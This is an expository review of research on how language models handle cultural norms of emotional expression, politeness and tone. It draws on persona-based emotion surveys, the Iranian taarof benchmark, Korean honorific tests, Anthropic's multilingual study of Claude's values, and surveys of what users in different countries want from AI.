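These tests ask which emotion a person would feel, while a display rule concerns how strongly to show it. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines expression, so it comes closer to testing whether models impose norms. It follows a 2024 study in which Shiran Dudy and colleagues gave language models a survey about mixed emotions and compared the answers with those of American and Japanese people. The models only partly matched the human patterns. Dudy also worked on the 2026 study, which uses her team's earlier method of repeating each question until the spread of answers is stable.

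The human data come from a survey by the psychologist Cristina Salvador and colleagues, published in 2024. The 598 participants were 198 White, non-Hispanic Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. They imagined talking with friends and family about four events: doing well in an exam, doing badly in one, learning that something good had happened to people close to them, and learning that something bad had. For each event, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions.

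Eight of the emotions were social. Four of these (friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame) were engaging emotions, which bind a person to others. The other four (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration) were disengaging emotions, which assert the individual. European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly than engaging ones, and Latin Americans did the reverse.

The Latin Americans gave higher ratings than the European Americans for both kinds of emotion, including emotions such as pride and anger. That might partly be because the tendency to choose higher numbers on a rating scale can differ between countries. Comparing the two kinds of emotion within each group largely avoids this problem, so the finding about European Americans' preference is firmer than the one about which group is more expressive. The Americans were also older, averaging 37 compared with 26 for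 the Mexicans and 24 for the Chileans, although Salvador and colleagues found no systematic effect of age.

### Six models take the survey

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the survey to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model, which appears in the paper as both 4o-mini and o4-mini. They prompted each model to answer as a White American, a Mexican or a Chilean. The questions for the Latin American personas were in Spanish, as they had been for the Latin American participants. The survey covered 12 emotions in each of four events, for 48 questions. Each model answered every question 190 times per persona, which produced 164,160 answers in total (48 × 190 × 3 × 6).

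To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. One can picture each set as piles of blocks on the numbers 1 to 6. The distance is the smallest average number of points by which the blocks must move to turn one set of piles into the other. For ratings from 1 to 6, it is

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(5) − G(5)|,

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of each group's ratings that are k or lower. Suppose half of one group answers 2 and half answers 4, while everyone in the other group answers 3. Both groups average 3, so their means look identical, but every block has to move one point and the Wasserstein distance is 1. The distance does not show which group gave higher ratings, so the researchers used a separate test, the Mann–Whitney U test, for direction.

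All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, whichever nationality they were playing. This matched the human data for Latin Americans but reversed the result for European Americans. Every model except Qwen even portrayed the White American as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than the Mexican and the Chilean. The excess was mostly in friendly feelings and closeness, not guilt or shame.

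The error is clearest in the case of one's own success in an exam. People in both groups said they would express pride and self-esteem more than friendliness and closeness, and this preference was stronger among European Americans. Most of the models' answers also favoured pride, but Gemini and Qwen put friendliness and closeness first when answering as the White American.

### Adding up the scores

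The researchers scored each model on the patterns in the human data. A model gained a point for reproducing a pattern and lost one for significantly reversing it. The paper reports nine patterns but lists only eight, and its totals for Phi and Qwen (2 and 4) do not match their individual results, which add up to 0 and 3. The totals below come from the individual results.

| Model | Original test | Higher temperature | English prompts for all personas |
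|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The maximum score is 8, but a model that ignored nationality could score 3. Three of the patterns hold for everyone, such as expressing positive emotions more than negative ones. Three more concern differences between the groups, and such a model would score 0 on these. The remaining two are the opposite preferences of European and Latin Americans, and giving the same answer for both groups would gain one point and lose the other. In the original test, no model scored higher than one that treated all three nationalities alike could have.

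Another discrepancy is that the paper's table of emotions labels anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, contrary to the definitions in the text. If the researchers had used those labels in their calculations, the results for negative emotions would be unreliable. It is probably a slip in the table, because the results section groups guilt with shame, and the researchers recovered all of the original human findings when they reanalysed the data.

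The scores also don't reflect how large the differences are. When a model gives nearly the same answer 190 times, a tiny difference between personas becomes statistically significant and counts as much as a large one.

### Narrow answers and higher temperatures

The models' answers varied much less than people's did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of ratings used,

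N = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of answers that are k. If answers fall evenly on three of the six ratings, N is 3. If 90% are 5 and the rest are 4, N is about 1.4. For the American persona, the models averaged 2.79, compared with 4.94 among the American participants. For Mexico and Chile they averaged about 3.3 and 3.2, and people in both countries averaged 5.26. The models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people.

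Part of the narrowness in the models' answers comes from the study's design. The researchers asked 198 different Americans, but they asked each model to answer 190 times as the same unspecified White American. One person answering the same question 190 times would also be fairly consistent. Giving the models personas of different ages, regions and temperaments would be a fairer test of whether they can reproduce a population's variety.

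Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, did not help. Most models' answers became hardly more varied. Qwen's became much more varied when it answered as the American, but its score fell from 3 to 0. The OpenAI model's score fell by one point between the two tests, even though it accepts only its default temperature, according to the paper's appendix. If the setting really stayed the same, a one-point change can be noise.

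### English prompts and forced choices

Asking the Latin American personas in English raised every model's score. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models have more information about Latin Americans in English than in Spanish. A simpler explanation may be that the models tend to give lower numbers in Spanish. In the original test, the American persona answered in English and the others in Spanish, so this tendency would make the Mexican and Chilean personas look less expressive. Using English for every persona removes this problem. All the changes in score came from the three patterns that compare one group with another, as this explanation predicts.

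Asking the American persona in Spanish would help decide between the two explanations. CULEMO gives no sign that using Spanish generally makes models perform worse, since GPT-4 matched Mexican answers about equally well in both languages.

In another version of the test, the models had to choose whether they would express an engaging or a disengaging emotion more strongly. All personas used English.

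| Model | Chose the engaging emotion as a European American | Chose the engaging emotion as a Latin American |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 55% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 70% |
| Phi 4 | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 97% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that only Gemini preferred disengaging emotions for European Americans, as the human participants did. But five of the six models correctly chose engaging emotions more often for Latin Americans than for European Americans. In this forced-choice format, most models chose engaging emotions too often for European Americans but still preserved a difference between the groups. Nobody has given people the forced-choice version, so the size of the error is unknown.

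The question format also changed the answers about overall expressiveness. When the question named both nationalities, four models usually picked the Latin American as more expressive, in line with the human data. None of the four had rated Latin Americans as more expressive when rating emotions one at a time. Qwen picked the Latin American only 2.4% of the time, although its separate ratings had matched the human result. An auditor who used only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what some of these models had learned.

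### A friendly default need not be American

The survey results suggest that language models can misrepresent Americans, a different problem from the usual complaint that they apply American norms to everyone. These models described a White American who shows more warmth towards others than pride, while White Americans described themselves as showing more pride than warmth. A sociable, positive manner in a chatbot is therefore not enough to identify its norms as American, and on this measure it looks slightly more Latin American.

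This argument is limited because the test did not measure what the models do when the prompt names no nationality. The bias towards engaging emotions appeared with every persona, so it is probably part of the default, but the researchers would need a fourth set of prompts, without a nationality, to confirm it.

The test also covers only one dimension of emotion. An American norm could show up in a preference for excitement over calm, the central contrast in affect valuation theory. A model could rate pride lower than Americans do and still rate excitement just as highly. The survey included feeling elated and calm, and the models rated both, but the researchers left these emotions out of their main comparisons.

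### The limits of persona prompts

Persona prompts sometimes reproduce national differences well. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 answered a ten-item personality questionnaire as Americans and South Koreans. It reproduced the direction of the human difference on all five traits, but its ratings were higher on average and varied less than human ratings.

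A model may also reproduce a real difference between cultures by relying on a stereotype. Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o gave people from five English-speaking countries distinct personalities, which they attribute to stereotypes. A stereotype of a reserved nation can raise a model's score when averages are compared while making its portrayal of most individuals worse.

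In another persona test, *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones* had GPT-4 play a synthetic sample of 829 Spaniards. The simulated Spaniards were unexpectedly much less extraverted than real ones, averaging 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.56. Their scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.67 against 1.83, so persona prompts do not always produce narrow answers.

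### Personality questionnaires in two languages

According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), researchers in China gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in a study published in *Royal Society Open Science*. Each chatbot answered as itself, with no assigned persona, 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese. Le Chat, which is French, also answered in French.

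Prompt language changed the scores, but not in a consistent direction. On openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese. These opposite shifts suggest that Chinese prompts did not simply bring out Chinese norms, because that should have moved both models' scores in the same direction. The chatbots also did not closely match people from their developers' countries.

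Other researchers have reported a more regular effect of language. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* describes a study in which an American and a Chinese model both expressed more interdependent and less independent attitudes when prompted in Chinese. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) accepts that the answers differed but disputes that they reveal deep-seated cultural patterns in the models. The opposite shifts in openness give some reason for caution, though openness is not the same as interdependence.

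Chatbots commonly describe themselves as cooperative, reliable and emotionally stable, as those in the Chinese study generally did. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality*, from November 2026, reports that seven models scored higher than 70 people on self-reported conscientiousness, agreeableness and stability. People tend to choose flattering answers on questionnaires, and PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that language models do so even more. A high agreeableness score may therefore show only that a model has learned which answers sound good.

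### Self-reports and conduct

A person can rate the statement "I am outgoing" by thinking back over parties and conversations, but a chatbot given the statement at the start of a chat usually has no record of its other conversations, so its rating is new text rather than a summary of past behaviour. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, point out that psychologists developed and validated personality questionnaires for humans, and that it is unclear whether they apply to language models. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies of models' personalities did little to check self-reports against behaviour.

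*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 3.10 out of 5 for extraversion, almost the same as the human average of 3.18. A user can infer little about tone from this score, such as whether GPT-5 will respond to news of a passed driving test with three exclamation marks or a polite sentence.

The same objection applies to the tests of emotion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models how strongly they would express feelings through gestures and facial expressions, which a text chatbot doesn't have. The answers reflect the models' predictions about how Americans, Mexicans and Chileans express emotion. A model could predict this accurately and still write to all three groups in the same breezy tone. Copying users' style might also let a model suit them even if its predictions are poor.

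The six models in the 2026 emotion study date from 2024 and 2025, and no published comparison with human data on emotional expression appears to include a model released in 2026. Newer models may know more about Americans or Latin Americans, but finding out whether they treat the two groups differently requires studying their replies. Researchers have begun to do this, and Tran (2026) reports in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* that one such study found Anthropic's Claude to be warmer in Arabic.

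## Politeness and warmth in chatbot replies: tests and real conversations

It is hard to say how warm a reply to a student in São Paulo should be, but some customs are more definite. Researchers have used these customs to test what models write to people, not just what the models predict people would feel. One is taarof, an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people decline things they want and make offers that others should not accept immediately.

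### A taxi fare in Iran

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios around taarof. In one, a taxi ride ends and the driver says, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would hear the offer as a courtesy, refuse it and insist on paying. A passenger from elsewhere might thank him warmly and get out, using polite words but not paying a driver who probably expected his fare.

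Each scenario gives the place, the two people's roles, some background and the other person's opening line, and the model has to reply. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and the rest call for a direct answer. Refusing every offer would not work. If a boss gets up to pour herself coffee and offers an employee some, he should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful.

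The researchers took the right behaviour for each scenario from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed these expectations. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met them. Its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

Five models from 2024 took the test: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. So did 33 people, who each answered 30 scenarios. A third of the people were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language at home while growing up in another country.

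| Respondents | Correct when the scenario calls for taarof | Correct when it calls for a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Someone who accepted every offer and compliment would score well in the last column and fail nearly everything in the other, so the models' high scores in the last column do not show that they can tell when taarof is out of place. If a respondent used taarof equally often in both kinds of scenario, the two scores would add up to about 100. The sum is 173 for native speakers, 124 for non-Iranians, and between 110 and 135 for the models. The models could therefore distinguish the two kinds of scenario slightly, roughly as well as people with no background in the custom.

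Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe this as a bias toward Western directness. Their test covers only Iranian norms, so it shows that the models' default did not fit Iran but cannot show that the default was Western. The models did best with gifts, and the researchers point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first. The models may have done well on widely shared customs and badly on less common ones.

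Native speakers also missed the expected answer almost one time in five. Some of those misses may be mistakes, but others probably occur because Iranians are less ceremonious than the literature on taarof suggests. A model that met every expectation in the benchmark might therefore seem too polite to people in Tehran. Each scenario also ends after one reply, so the test cannot show whether a model would stop refusing and accept the coffee at the right point.

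### What raised the scores

Removing the words "in Iran" from the scenarios made little difference to GPT-4o, Claude or DeepSeek, but translating the scenarios into Persian weakened their default considerably. DeepSeek's accuracy on scenarios that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's by 33 points and Claude's by 25. The two smaller models gained 11 to 13 points. In the emotion tests described earlier, however, prompting in the local language usually did not help, and it greatly reduced GPT-4's accuracy in Amharic.

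English may also make the taarof test harder than it should be. An Iranian driver's offer follows a familiar pattern in Persian, but an English speaker who says "be my guest" might mean it. Part of the improvement could come from restoring a cue that translation removed.

Some of the correct answers came from a stereotype about Iranian men and women. In one scenario, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "especially given our genders". In another, it refused to let a female friend pay for dinner on the grounds that men should pay. The rules of taarof in these scenarios are the same for men and women, but GPT-4o was right 44% of the time when the user was a woman and 31% when the user was a man. Claude showed a similar gap.

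Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% did what taarof requires. In one scenario, someone praises a student's handwriting, and he replies that he has been practising a lot. The reply is civil, but it accepts a compliment that taarof expects him to play down. Scoring politeness on a single scale can miss this difference, a problem discussed earlier in connection with Brown and Levinson's theory.

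Llama 3 could learn the custom quickly. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on held-out scenarios that call for taarof from 37% to 58%. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 79%, close to the native speakers' score. Accuracy on the other scenarios also rose, from 63% to 70%, so the model was not simply refusing everything, though that rise amounts to only two scenarios out of 27. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, which may have inflated the trained model's score. Even so, the gap was so easy to narrow that it looks more like a lack of training than a limit on what such models can do.

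### Honorifics in Korean and Japanese

In many languages, a chatbot has to choose how much respect to show the reader, a choice it can avoid in English. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages, gives the example of Javanese, in which "me" is *kula* in formal speech and *aku* among friends. A chatbot writing Javanese has to choose a register as soon as it mentions itself, and the wrong one may sound impolite or awkward.

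Korean speakers make a similar choice in how they end a sentence. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as assistants in cars. The models were told which of three speech levels to use: *hae*, for family and close friends; *haeyo*, which is polite but relaxed; or *hapsyo*, which is formal and suits a greeting or a safety alert. They generally stayed polite but often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Few drivers would be insulted by the mix-up, though switching between the two might sound odd. Because the instructions named the speech level, the test measures how well models control their register, not which one they would choose by default.

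The AI judges had the same trouble with honorifics as the models. The eight that Jeong and colleagues tested agreed with people on an average of 69% of honorific judgments. For *hapsyo*, three agreed only 39% of the time. People accepted 21 of the 54 *hapsyo* replies, which is also 39%, so those three judges may have approved every one. Adding a simple program that checks sentence endings raised overall agreement to 94%. The researchers measured this improvement on the same replies that had exposed the problem, so it could be a little smaller on new ones.

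This matters beyond cars because AI judges do much of the scoring in studies of chatbots. A judge that cannot distinguish between two polite registers will score a model as handling both correctly.

A very small model can adjust its register if the situation is clear. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese model small enough to run on a phone. Each item had two possible continuations and two versions of a scenario, which differed in a social detail such as who is speaking to whom. The model's choice of continuation changed with the scenario on 93% of the 56 honorific items, but on only 43% of the items testing indirect refusals, such as declining with a hesitant *chotto* ("a little"). Braun concludes that a difference in length between the polite and blunt refusals spoiled the second comparison. Braun also wrote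 the items himself, and choosing between two ready-made endings is easier than composing a reply.

Users often leave out the social detail that such a test supplies. An English email to a manager may not reveal her rank, which leaves a model translating it into Japanese without the information it needs to choose the right honorifics. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) therefore compares GPT-4.5's translations after a plain request with those after a prompt explaining that an American subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor. If that explanation is enough to fix the honorifics, the errors came from missing context rather than from a failure to learn the Japanese norm.

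*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) varies how polite the user is, in English, Hindi and Spanish, and measures how the replies of five models change. This can show whether rude users get worse answers, but not whether the answers would sound right to people in Delhi or Madrid.

### Claude in 20 languages

Benchmarks use invented situations, and most real requests have no standard answer. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, draws on 309,815 real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. In each one, the user had asked for something subjective, such as advice about a new job or a quarrel with a friend. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the conversations came from two weeks in May. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6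 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai.

The study describes replies by their values, which are considerations, such as encouragement or accuracy, that a reply states or displays. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had found 3,307 values in earlier conversations. Anthropic grouped them into 339, and Claude then marked each one as present or absent in each conversation, producing about 105 million labels. A statistical procedure condensed these labels into four axes, based on which values tend to occur together.

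| Axis | Values toward the first end | Values toward the second end | Languages that stand out at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
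| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

Languages differed most on the second and fourth axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour, and affirmed people's ideas more. In English and Russian, it was more inclined to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations. They would capture little more than 1% if the 339 labels were unrelated, so the pattern is real. But the axes miss the other 85%, so a language could differ from the others in ways they don't capture.

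These results suggest that Claude changes its manner from language to language rather than translating a single one. Of the 20 languages, English gets some of the least warm replies, which is some evidence against the complaint that chatbots export American cheerfulness. However, the scale measures only how far each language departs from the sample average, and that average could itself be far too gushing, or too stiff, for everyone.

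A shift toward warmth also has two possible meanings. Because an axis measures the balance between two groups of values, replies in Hindi would move toward the warm end if they contained more encouragement, or if they contained the same encouragement but fewer corrections. Fewer corrections would be worse for someone who wanted to know what was wrong with her plan.

### Comparing like with like

People may use Claude for different things in different languages, which can make its replies warmer on average in one language than in another even if it treats everyone the same. Suppose that 60% of its replies about relationships and 20% of its replies about business are warm in every language. If relationships made up 70% of the conversations in Hindi and 30% of those in Russian, and business made up the rest, 48% of the Hindi replies would be warm, compared with 32% of the Russian ones. Anthropic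 therefore controlled statistically for the task and topic of each conversation, which removes such gaps to the extent that the categories are fine enough to capture them.

The company also controlled for the values that users expressed. Friendly messages tend to get friendly answers, so without this control the friendliness of Hindi speakers could be mistaken for a property of Claude. The adjusted results show whether Claude would reply differently to equally friendly people, not how much the replies users see differ. If people write more warmly in Hindi than in Russian and Claude responds in kind, the replies they see differ by more than the study reports.

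The differences between conversations are much larger than the differences between averages. Anthropic gives the positions of the three models in standard deviations, and the warmest, Sonnet 4.6, is 0.17 above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, the chance that a random reply from a group is warmer than a random reply from the whole sample is

P = Φ(d / √2),

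where d is the group's distance from the mean in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For Sonnet 4.6 this gives 55%, barely better than a coin toss. A language whose replies averaged half a standard deviation toward warmth would reach 64%. The remaining 36% of the time, the reply from the warmer language would be the cooler of the two. No single user could notice a tilt of this size from a few chats, though it could add up over millions of them.

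### Claude as the labeller

According to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6 assigned all the labels, including those for its own replies. If it overrated its own warmth, that would distort the comparison between the three models. The greater worry for the comparison between languages is that it might rate the same tone differently in Hindi and English.

Grammar could cause this. Anthropic's description of the warm replies in Hindi and Arabic includes polite language, and Hindi builds honorifics into its grammar. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), a study of Hindi and Bengali honorifics, notes that English has no obligatory honorific marking. Claude might classify the ordinary respectful form of a Hindi verb as warm even when the writer had no neutral alternative. The Korean judges show that models can be poor at detecting such differences, although those judges were older or smaller models.

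Anthropic tested for this by having 800 conversations translated into eight languages, The Decoder reports. If Claude assigns the same labels to a conversation in English and in Hindi, the language alone is not changing its judgment. This is a sensible check, but a translator also has to choose a level of politeness, so the two versions may differ in tone. The company does not rule out some remaining bias. In the earlier study, human reviewers endorsed 98.8% of the values Claude had extracted. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes but less so about subtle ones, since people find it easy to agree with a plausible label they are shown.

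Anthropic also points out that the results match its models' reputations, with Sonnet 4.6 warm and Opus 4.7 inclined to hedge. The Decoder objects that Anthropic itself had described the models this way, so the match is not independent confirmation. This check also doesn't test the results for languages, which had no such reputations. Ratings of a few hundred replies in each language by native speakers who hadn't seen Claude's labels would give better evidence than either check.

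### A business plan in Hindi and Russian

To illustrate what the differences could mean, Anthropic describes two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The example is hypothetical and could turn out in more than one way.

Readers interpret feedback by the standards they are used to. If Hindi-speaking advisers usually open with generous praise, the Hindi speaker may discount it and find the reservations further down, just as an Iranian passenger does not take the driver's offer literally. The Hindi and Russian speakers would then reach the same opinion of the plan from very different replies, and a Hindi reply as blunt as the Russian one would mislead her by making an average plan sound hopeless. If she does not discount the praise, she may hear too little criticism and put her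 savings into a bad plan.

The study lacks the human baseline needed to decide between these possibilities. Researchers would need to know how respected advisers in each language phrase their feedback and what their clients conclude from it. Without that, they cannot tell whether the gap between Hindi and Russian is too large, too small or about right, so they cannot use the study to test for level errors or flattening.

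Other kinds of research do not fill this gap. Russian students rated smiling strangers as less intelligent, so perhaps Russians also prefer less effusive advice. But the same reasoning would predict especially warm replies in English, because European Americans value excitement highly, and Claude's English replies are among the most rigorous. English is also a poor proxy for American culture, since people in Lagos, Mumbai and Manchester write to Claude in English too. Similarly, norms for displaying emotion may differ as much between Arabic speakers in Morocco and Oman as between speakers of some different languages.

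Anthropic says it does not know how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be adapting to the conversational norms of each language, or its training may have worked better in some languages than in others. The company proposes asking speakers what they want. The variation in Claude's tone is evidence that it does not sound the same everywhere, but until someone asks speakers, it is unclear whether that tone suits them.

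### When names and wording pass for culture

Variation can look like cultural fit for trivial reasons. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations. From the stories and reports, the researchers extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as apple pie, a character called Monsieur Léon and the Moon Festival.

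An AI system rated each marker's relevance to the English, French and Chinese contexts on a scale from 1 to 7. In every comparison, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context of their own language. An auditor using only these scores could conclude that the models write culturally grounded stories in all three languages.

Feng and colleagues then tested how much of this depended on surface features of the text by training a simple classifier to predict which language a marker came from. With three languages, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

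| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original marker | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names replaced by a neutral token | 55.8% |

The first result is trivial because Chinese and French use different scripts. The other two are more useful. The classifier lost about two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing once it could no longer rely on the original wording and names. It still did better than random guessing, so the markers do differ in content.

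Names have some value as evidence. A Chinese story about Grandma Li in Beijing is more appropriate than one about Ms. Brown in New York, so replacing every name with a token removes some genuine culture along with the shortcuts. But a model could change the names in a story without changing how the characters behave. The evidence is also more limited than the number of outputs suggests, because only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any of the markers the researchers included.

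In another part of the audit, the researchers tested whether a probe could predict if a story's main character was female or male after they deleted names and words such as "she". The deletions lowered the probe's score, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, from 0.999 to 0.634 for English stories but only from 0.998 to 0.994 for French ones. French adjectives and participles agree in gender with the person they describe, so their endings still indicated the character's gender. A labeller might similarly infer politeness from Hindi verb forms.

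The equivalent mistake with chatbot replies would be to treat a respectful greeting, a local name or a well-chosen proverb as proof that the reply follows local norms. A model could address an Iranian driver in beautifully courteous Persian and still accept the free ride. Translation is a poor way to check for this because it removes too much. Jeong and colleagues left the Korean honorifics out of their table of translated examples because the distinction between *haeyo* and *hapsyo* is lost in English.

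An auditor could have native speakers analyze the replies in the original language. For feedback on a business plan, they could record how much praise comes before the first criticism, whether the reply states its main objection or hints at it, and whether it recommends going ahead. Advisers from the same country could answer the same requests, and the native speakers could assess both sets of replies without knowing which came from Claude.

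## What users want from a model's emotional style, and how it changes their own

People may not want a chatbot to behave as their neighbours do, so a reply can follow local manners perfectly and still annoy the reader. Breaking those manners may do no harm if the reader doesn't mind and keeps writing as before. The word "impose" implies not only a mismatch with local norms but also that a model's manner is unwelcome, or that users pick it up without choosing to.

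### Machines with feelings

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal future AI. Each person read about one of six systems, such as a tutor, a well-being manager or a factory inspector, then chose between pairs of descriptions.

| The ideal AI... | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
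|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it is for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. European Americans rated control much higher (4.21) than connection (2.61), while Chinese respondents rated the two almost equally (3.72 and 3.81). Ge and her colleagues, who include Jeanne Tsai, offer an explanation similar to Tsai's account of ideal affect. They suggest that people used to changing their surroundings want AI to be a tool, while people used to adjusting to their surroundings are more open to AI as a partner.

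About three-quarters of the European Americans surveyed wanted a machine with no feelings at all. Affect valuation theory might have suggested a different result, since European Americans value excitement more than Chinese people do. But having feelings is different from showing them, and someone who wants a tool may still enjoy its congratulations. The survey also had no question about which feelings the AI should have, so the Chinese respondents may have pictured a calm companion.

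The Chinese sample was younger and had more men, but the main differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A bigger limitation is that all participants judged an imagined machine. The analysis also combines answers about tutors with answers about factory inspectors, though few people would want friendship from a factory inspector.

Later work on chatbots found a similar pattern. In *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) found that students of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to a human, more than students of European background did. These scenarios were also hypothetical (PsyPost, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*). *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analyzed about a million social media posts,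 which come closer to real experience, and found generally positive emotions in China and ambivalence in the United States. In both countries, people felt better about the agents they perceived as warm.

A much larger survey, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers Claude users in 159 countries. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, an AI interviewer asked them what they want from AI, whether they have got it and what scares them. Any user with views on tone would have had to raise them unprompted.

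### Trying out warmer chatbots

In the first experiment of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI. This may not have been a preference for warmth, since fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned warmth when explaining what had made the chatbot seem human or not, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% its speed.

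The second experiment varied the chatbot's manner for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The plainest version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Some versions presented the chatbot as more human, with a name, slang, emojis and uneven response times. Separately, the researchers varied whether it showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

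The humanlike versions made Brazilians more willing to use the chatbot again, more trusting of AI and more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, all three measures fell among people who got the informal presentation without the added warmth.

The evidence that a chatty style works well in Brazil and badly in Japan is thin, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the country results as exploratory. Only about 100 people per country saw each version. With six outcomes, three versions and six countries, there are 108 estimates, and about five of those would be significant at the 5% level even if the versions made no difference anywhere. The three Japanese results also come from the same hundred or so people, so one unusual group could have produced them all. If the drop in Japan is real, slang may not be the cause, because the informal version also made people wait.

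In the pooled results, which are firmer, people wrote more to the most humanlike version than to the plainest (d = 0.25), but they entrusted no more to it in a game played for real stakes. The chatbot also wrote more, without being instructed to, and the researchers suspect that each side's wordiness encouraged the other's. A chatbot's manner can therefore change how people write to it within minutes. The experiment did not measure how much feeling people expressed, but the team has released the conversations, so someone could count the emotion words and exclamation marks.

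*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) reports that Americans showed more empathy across cultures if a conversation with a discussion chatbot had left them pleased and satisfied, but found no such pattern among Latin Americans. The paper suggests that Latin Americans felt less culturally aligned with the chatbot. The American result is an indirect association, and people who are easily pleased may also report more empathy.

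### Reasons to prefer an outsider

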